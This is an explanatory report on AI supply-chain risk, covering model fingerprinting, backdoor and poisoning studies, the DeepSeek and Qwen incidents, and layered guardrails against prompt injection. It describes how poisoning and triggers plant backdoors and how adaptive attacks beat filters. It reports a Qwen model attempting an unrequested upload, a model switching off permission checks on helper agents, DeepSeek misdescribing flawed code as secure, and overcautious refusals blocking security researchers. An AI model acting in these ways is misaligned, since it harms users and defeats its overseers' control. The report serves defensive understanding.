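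A company worried about hidden flaws needs the history of the weights and the training data, since a backdoor in a base model can survive further training. Florian Brand, a doctoral student at Trier University whom Maruccia quotes, considers the base model's origin less important than the further training that turns it into a useful agent. That may be true of the product's quality, but a customer still needs to know the base model to find out whether a flaw reported in Kimi also affects Composer.

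### Fingerprints in weights and behaviour

When a vendor does not name the base model, or a customer doubts the vendor's claim, comparing the product's model with known models can provide some evidence. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Further training usually changes a model's weights without removing all the original patterns. Weight fingerprinting means checking for the patterns that remain.

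Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit is one such tool. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* explains that the kit first compares the two models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, calculates five measures from their weights. The first compares how the lists of numbers that represent each token relate to one another, and the second compares the magnitudes of those lists. The third examines small layers that keep values in range, which change little in further training. The fourth compares how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last, and the fifth directly compares a sample of individual weights. The kit combines the five measures into a score from 0 to 1.

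The score excludes each model's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Developers often reuse one another's tokenizers, so two unrelated models can have the same one. For example, StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer but have different origins.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones, counting any score of 0.70 or more as a match. It found 94.6% of the related pairs, missing three, and 98.1% of its matches were correct, with one unrelated pair wrongly matched. The errors involved drastic changes to a model's structure, such as distilling a model with 12 layers into one with four. A vendor might therefore be able to hide a model's origin by distilling it. Cisco built the tool and chose the test pairs, so an independent test might give different results.

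VAIL's method fingerprints a model by its behaviour instead of its weights. It gives each model the same fixed input and records its logits, the scores the model assigns to every possible next token. From these it calculates a matrix, or grid of numbers, that describes in simplified form how the model turns input into output. The fingerprint consists of the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues, which summarise how strongly it stretches or shrinks what passes through it. VAIL then gives each pair of models a similarity score between 0 and 1.

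### Testing the fingerprints on Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues tested both methods on Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company NVIDIA. According to public documentation, NVIDIA built some Nemotron models on its own weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers could therefore check the fingerprints against the models' documented origins.

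VAIL's catalogue held fingerprints of 1,159 models, including 46 Nemotron models. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the 100 most similar models in the catalogue belonged to the Qwen family. Cisco's catalogue had only 184 models, including 37 Nemotron models, so they used the 15 most similar. In both cases, this was a little over 8% of the catalogue.

Qwen models made up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue. If origin had no effect on similarity, they should have made up about the same share of each Nemotron model's neighbours. For the 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen, their average share was 28.1%, which is 1.89 times their share of the catalogue (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.24).

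| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Ratio to 14.9% base rate | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Ratio to 12.0% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 1.89 | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% | 1.37 | 11.9% | 0.99 |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that the documentation predicts. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers randomly reassigned the models' shares among the groups 100,000 times. Only one reassignment of VAIL's figures gave an ordering as strong as the real one, and none of Cisco's did. Models from other companies did not show the same excess of Qwen neighbours. In VAIL's catalogue, Google's models had them at exactly the base rate, and Meta's had far fewer.

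The two methods give different results for the Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights. Qwen models made up the share of neighbours expected by chance under Cisco's weight fingerprint, but a larger share under VAIL's behavioural fingerprint. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to produce synthetic data, and training on such data could make a model behave like Qwen without containing any of its weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation is possible, but they cannot rule out that differences between the catalogues or the methods account for the results.

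Individual models also differ widely from the averages. In VAIL's results, Qwen's share of neighbours ranged from 0% to 54% for the models built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's weights. In Cisco's results, both groups ranged from 7% to 33%. A model with a share of 25% could therefore belong to either group. This statistic can show that one family of models is connected to another, but it cannot identify the parent of a single model. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent, as in Cisco's test of 111 pairs, works better for that.

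A close match doesn't prove that one model was built on another, because their developers may have used the same data, the same teacher model or similar training goals. The researchers took the models' true history from public documents, which may be incomplete. Several Nemotron models are also variants of one another, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Each company was also testing its own method, on a case where the answers were already public.

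### What a customer can check

A customer usually cannot run either test on a commercial product. Cisco's tool needs downloadable weights. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, but Cursor offers Composer only through its own product, so outsiders don't have Composer's weights to compare with them. VAIL's method doesn't read the weights, but it needs exact control of the input and access to the logits. A typical built-in assistant allows neither, because it adds a system prompt to the input and returns only text.

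The vendor or an auditor with access to the weights could run the comparison. The result would apply only to the file they tested, so the customer would still need evidence that the product uses that file. A search for an unknown parent works only if the parent is in the database. Cisco's first public database covered about 150 base models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models.

Customers therefore still depend mainly on what developers choose to disclose. Chang and colleagues describe disclosure about the resources behind models as incomplete and uneven, citing the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses how much developers reveal about their models. That edition predates Composer and SWE-1.5, so it cannot show whether disclosure has improved since. Cursor and Cognition now name their base models, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*,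 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the data Cursor added when training Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

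## What a model can inherit from its training

A customer who knows that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 knows where to look for inherited flaws, but can't tell from that alone whether there are any. A model's behaviour comes from all of its training material, including text and weights from people the software vendor has never dealt with. If the model learned harmful behaviour from that material, the vendor can unknowingly pass it on to customers.

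Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, an odd string of characters or a certain kind of file name. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

### Ways in

Poisoning means putting harmful examples into the data a developer will use to train a model. In pretraining, the model learns from vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so an attacker can publish pages and wait for a developer to collect them. Later training uses much smaller sets of examples. Outsiders can rarely add to these sets directly, but developers often buy examples from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

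An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. Developers distribute models as checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and anyone who can replace that file can substitute a different model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list altered tokenizers and malicious adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. They recommend digital signatures, which let a vendor confirm that a file is the one its developer released. However, a signature doesn't show whether the developer's training data was clean.

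A model can inherit some flaws without any attack. A student model can pick up a trait from the teacher model whose outputs it learned from, and a developer's training choices can have unintended side effects.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure pretraining poisoning as a share of the training data, and typically assumed that the attacker controlled about 0.1% of it. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of a large enough dataset is impractical to plant.

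Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic or Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text grew with model size. The researchers also gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

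The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

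If the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays roughly constant, an attacker's work hardly grows as models get bigger, and developers' demand for more web text gives the attacker more places to publish them. Filtering also becomes harder. A developer whose data contained 10,000 poisoned documents would have to remove 99% of them to get down to 100, the number that proved too few for the attack to work.

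The researchers found the same pattern in later training. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service for customising it. A software vendor could therefore give a closed model a backdoor by training it on poisoned data, without access to its weights. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for harmful requests with the trigger to succeed more than 90% of the time.

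But writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current commercial standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In the best-known early experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then gave the models ordinary safety training. The backdoors survived, and larger models were more likely to keep them. But as Souly and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pretraining. In a side experiment by Souly's team, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

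Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining through agent training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. All of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's address when the trigger appeared.

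They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent read. The other was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the poisoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success, ordinary file path | Attack success, rare string |
|---|---|---|
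| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command even once. Their reason is that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, but the table's figures overstate the chance of success in any single attempt.

The backdoor clearly survived clean training, but the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant it. The poisoned 0.1% was equivalent to about 500,000 documents of the average length used. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the same trigger at the full amount in a matching run. With 50,000 documents, the rate was even lower, at 0.8%. The researchers attributed this to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these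 lower amounts.

This study also does not replicate the 2025 study at a larger scale. Its biggest model is less than a third the size of Souly's, and because every model saw the same amount of text, the results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training text. There appears to be no published test of whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for a model larger than Souly's. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small ones.

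An attacker may be able to alter even 0.1% of some datasets. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public collection of training text. Nobody has carried out this attack.

The rare-string trigger would also make a new form of prompt injection possible. A stranger can already send email to the mail assistant described earlier. If the underlying model had a backdoor, a message containing only a meaningless string could activate it, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions might let that message through.

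### Traits passed on by a teacher

A student model learns whatever its teacher's examples show, so a teacher that writes insecure code will produce a student that does the same. A developer can look for such examples and remove them, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this may not be enough. The researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. A similar effect appeared with a teacher trained to behave badly.

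The hidden transfer generally failed when the teacher and student had different base models. A trait is therefore unlikely to pass this way from, say, an American company's closed model to a student built on Kimi. The transfer matters more when a developer trains one version of an open-weight model on examples written by another, modified version. Many developers work from the same few base models, so this may not be unusual.

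Some inherited traits are easy to reduce once a developer knows about them. Nous Research, a Texas company that trains models, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 53 million tokens to counter its political slant. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% in Nous's own evaluation. Nous could measure its progress because it knew which subjects to ask about. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't measure progress in removing it this way.

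### What testing can reveal

Standard tests would not have detected the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. Screening the training data is also difficult, because the most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose with no format for a filter to recognise.

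Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, and Willison (2025) argues that without it, even with the weights, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it writes. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical, because a harmful command has to appear at that point, whatever triggered it.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

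In all the experiments so far, researchers planted the flaw themselves in models they controlled. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone planting a backdoor in a major commercial model, but this is limited reassurance because backdoors easily escape testing. Two companies have reported suspicious behaviour in released Chinese models, though the cause is disputed in both cases.

In November 2025, the American security software company CrowdStrike published its tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. CrowdStrike asked the model to write code for 50 tasks, adding irrelevant words or phrases to the prompts. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the added wording and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, and scored every answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Technology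 Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* adds that CrowdStrike used the full 671-billion-parameter model and also tested Western models for comparison.

DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms, compared with 16% for a Western competitor, according to Cyber Daily. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. R1 also refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even when its written reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer.

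CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* gives an example of the extra flaws. When asked for code to process PayPal payments, R1 first produced a secure version. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and produced a program that was not valid PHP, the language requested. R1 still described the result as following PayPal's best practices.

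The headline figure of "50% more" bugs is a relative increase and an upper limit. The rate of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2%, or about eight percentage points. With 250 answers for each version of the wording, that is roughly 68 vulnerable answers instead of the 48 or so expected at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, some would look worse than average by chance, so the highest figures probably overstate the effect. The effect also doesn't closely match a backdoor in the usual sense, because R1 often wrote vulnerable code without any of these words.

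In a passage quoted by Lawfare, CrowdStrike says that training R1 to favour the Chinese Communist Party may have unintentionally taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, which then affected unrelated work. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow subject can worsen its answers on many others. CrowdStrike also notes that models from elsewhere may have their own triggers. Cybernews mentions a 2026 study by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, which found that some Chinese models write more vulnerable code under certain conditions. This gives some support to the idea that such triggers exist, but does not establish intent.

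An accidental association can do a customer the same damage as a planted one. Vendors often describe the customer's business or location in the system prompt, so an organisation working with Tibetans or Uyghurs could receive worse code than its competitors without anyone noticing.

### Qwen's attempt to reach a server in Beijing

Cohere, a Canadian company, published its finding about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview model that Alibaba had released in August, on 26 October 2026. Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with Qwen, as CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* points out.

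*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere gave the model an exercise from a Microsoft benchmark, which measures how well AI agents handle the work of security analysts. The exercise called for a rule that would detect malicious downloads. In one run, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection, so nothing left the machine. The string contained none of the information the model had gathered.

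This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere then looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of its own command and collecting hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of them, the model used the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

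These percentages are much higher than one in 100,000, but they measure how the model finishes a suspicious command that someone else has started, not how often it would start one. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports a likely explanation from outside researchers. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if these often saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. Cohere accepts that the behaviour may be left over from training and says it cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

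Other critics thought the upload might have been part of the job. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, quotes several who work in security or AI. One suggested that the model was creating activity to inspect the resulting logs, which would be unsafe but not necessarily malicious. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that it was "a training artifact" and called the finding overblown. Franzen points out a weakness in the theory that the model was testing its rule. The rule was meant to detect a download followed by running a script, but the model attempted an upload.

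The destination is also in doubt. When Franzen requested the storage area's address, Alibaba's server replied that no such area existed. This makes it less likely that the destination could collect data, although the area might have existed when Cohere ran its test. If nobody holds the storage name, a stranger may be able to register it and would then receive whatever the model sent.

Cohere later released its records and a script for repeating the test. One sceptic who examined them was persuaded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of an Alibaba backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. Cohere has not published results of the same test for any other model, including its own, so we cannot tell whether Qwen is unusual. An American model that sometimes tried to save files to Amazon's cloud might have attracted much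 less attention.

Cohere estimates that even at a rate of one in 100,000, a product handling 10 million agent actions a week could see about 100 such attempts. A customer testing the product beforehand would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

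## Guardrails that customers cannot inspect

Testing can easily miss a rare flaw that a model inherited from its training, so customers depend on guardrails to stop such a flaw from doing harm. The guardrails also have to resist prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its own rules, for example to get help writing malware. A product can have five layers of guardrails. The model provider builds some and the software vendor builds others, and the customer can rarely examine any of them.

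### From refusal training to limits on actions

Refusal training is the first guardrail, because the provider builds it into the model's weights. The provider trains the model on examples of requests to decline until it usually declines similar ones. This catches most plain requests for harmful help in every product that uses the model. It works less well on unfamiliar requests and in long conversations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model it released that September, the model sometimes refused a request and then supplied closely related practical detail. Neither the vendor nor the customer can inspect this training in a closed model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a vendor can weaken a model's refusals by training it further.

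The software vendor writes the system prompt, and a good one makes the model safer. Anthropic tested its September model on harmful requests in seven languages. Adding the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, raised the share of harmless replies from 94.67% to 99.53%. The model also refused 0.34% of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, compared with none without a system prompt.

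A system prompt is only text, so an attacker's text can compete with it. It is also hard to keep secret. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker published what was allegedly the system prompt of Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover a prompt and to keep secrets out of it. Customers usually can't read the prompt, although they have a better reason to than most people.

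The provider, the vendor or both may run an input classifier, an input filter that uses a model instead of a list of rules. It catches familiar kinds of injected instruction, but text worded like ordinary office business can get past it, as the EchoLeak email did. Making the classifier stricter also blocks more legitimate text. Customers seldom know how strict it is, or whether a refusal came from the classifier or from the model. In June 2026 Anthropic began sending machine-readable refusal codes to software that calls its models, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The codes should help vendors tell whether the classifier or the model refused, but customers will benefit only if vendors pass the codes on.

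An output classifier does the same job for the reply, so it can catch forbidden content however the user worded the request. It will miss harm that doesn't appear in the reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks. As with the input classifier, the provider or the vendor sets the rules, and the customer can at most change a few settings.

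The last layer limits which of the model's tool calls may run, sometimes using another classifier. The vendor designs most of these limits, but customers usually have more control over this layer than any other, through permissions and approval settings. The limits can stop a harmful action whatever caused it, including a backdoor. They fail when the attacker needs only actions the assistant is allowed to take. The model itself also occasionally bypasses them. In internal use of its September model, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task.

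### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the same model, with identical weights, under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access. At launch, all of them were in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

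In Fable 5.1, a small detector called a probe monitors the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. When something appears related to hacking, the probe passes it to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable's place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 already worked this way in June.

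The two versions therefore differ greatly in what they will do. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired throughout its hacking tests and left it performing about as well as Opus 4.8. Large customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for flaws.

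A safety score for the model can mislead a customer in the same way. The 94.67% and 99.53% figures both come from the same weights, tested without the filters Anthropic adds in normal service. A vendor that builds its own product on those weights will get a different figure, depending on its system prompt and filters.

One safeguard can weaken another. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, and 56.87% of its injection attempts succeeded. Every success came through a response from Opus 4.8, an older model to which the classifiers used as safeguards had diverted about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers determined which requests it received. In a separate Gray Swan test, attacks rarely succeeded, and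 at about the same rate, whichever model answered. Even so, a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection would often have got Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

### When each company relies on the other

Splitting the guardrails between two companies creates gaps that neither may notice. In long test conversations about child safety, the September model behaved appropriately 84% of the time with no system prompt and 100% of the time on claude.ai. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the bare model to add their own safety instructions. A vendor that has seen only the second figure might think the provider has already dealt with the problem, while the provider expects the vendor to add safeguards.

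Anthropic also runs probes against prompt injection in many of its own products. Those probes reduced the attack success rate in the coding test from 56.87% to 12.80%. A company that uses Claude inside another vendor's product has to ask whether that product has similar protection.

The developer of an open-weight model might not run any filters, because it never handles the requests. For example, Cursor and the company that hosts its Composer 2 model, not Moonshot, are responsible for any filter around it.

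Products that use several models have a further gap in their protection. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking, and its testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its answers with the work of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. But a provider's filter can check only the requests sent to that provider, so when a vendor sends one task to several models, only the vendor can check the whole task.

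### What the error rates mean

Guardrails sometimes let attacks through and sometimes block harmless requests. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a guardrail blocks.

The attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts in their competition, so the 8,648 successes give a rate of 3.2%. Counting only the 67,634 attempts that participants formally submitted for judging would give 12.8%.

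The number of harmless requests for each attack also matters. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 harmless requests and ten attacks in a day. A filter that catches nine of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% will block 100 harmless requests, so 92% of its alarms will be wrong. Staff who see mostly false alarms may well start to ignore them or ask for the filter to be turned down.

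A low attack success rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attack attempts are not independent, as Gray Swan's results for very strong attacks on an earlier Anthropic model show. The Decoder reports these results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

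| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula overestimates the danger here, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that one deployment in 100 fails every time and the rest never do. A hundred attempts against a deployment chosen at random would still have only a 1% chance of success.

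Other effects make repeated attacks more dangerous than the formula implies. An attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt. One attack can also hit many victims. Anthropic gives the example of an email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every assistant that summarises it. But repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. The formula is a useful warning against treating 1% as safe, but it can't predict what will happen to a particular product.

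### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Developers often test a guardrail on a published collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave twelve defences a harder test by adapting their attacks to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

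| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking of the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Further training of the model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Google's Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones. Microsoft uses it alongside other protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

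The success rate of nine in ten may not apply to attacks on commercial products, because Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power, and in the tests of filters their program could see how confident the filter was, which an outsider normally can't. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

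Fixed tests make a defence look stronger than it is for two main reasons. Its developer may have trained it on the same attacks or close relatives of them. If so, a good score shows only that it recognises what it has seen before. The attacks also become outdated, because they were usually written to beat an earlier model, whereas a real attacker works on the current one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used tests, meaning that they score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

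Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, illustrates the problem. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. In coding tasks, an older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. When Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the order reversed, with rates of 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker highly permissive because Gray Swan trained and tested it on the same 40 scenarios.

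### Results from competitions and recent models

People are still better than programs at finding new attacks. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition that several model providers sponsored. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 succeeded, including some against every model. On average, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

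In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates for 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers consider these rates an upper limit for single-step attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is about a ninth of the 4.7% in Gray Swan's test of very strong attacks. The competition's average includes every participant's failed experiments, while customers have more to fear from the few skilled attackers.

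The type of product matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a much larger effect for the browser agent built on Opus 4.8, where safeguards cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. Customers can't compare these figures with OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's report covers only known attacks on one kind of feature and uses a score where higher is better.

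Gray Swan's benchmark allows some comparison between providers. The table gives the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), September's from Anthropic, and December's from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

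| Published in 2026 | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | Meta's Muse Spark, 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1.0%; Claude Opus 5, 4.8% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7%; Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

Figures from different months are not comparable, because Gray Swan keeps changing the attacks. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. In December's results, the high rates for Kimi and Nemotron matter to vendors that build on open-weight models, because those vendors would have to add the missing protection themselves.

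Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, though it also sells testing and developed some of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. PromptArmor, another security company, offers a rival test of office tasks, *FrontierBreach*, and claims it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. However, Gray Swan reports a 2.5% attack success rate against the same model.

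### Wrongful refusals

Strict guardrails also obstruct legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, security researchers complained that it refused to help with defence. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said it rejected any request even loosely connected with hacking, including one to read a blog post, according to The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026). Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to an older model. That average is a poor guide to a security team's experience, because the team's requests are much more likely to set off the filter than most people's.

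Anthropic later loosened the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic reports that it mistakenly blocks fewer requests than it did at Fable 5's launch. It accepts that some mistaken blocks will continue because it wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. A software vendor that builds a security product on Fable 5.1 is subject to that decision, and its customers may see only a refusal or a poorer answer.

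### Whether to keep guardrails secret

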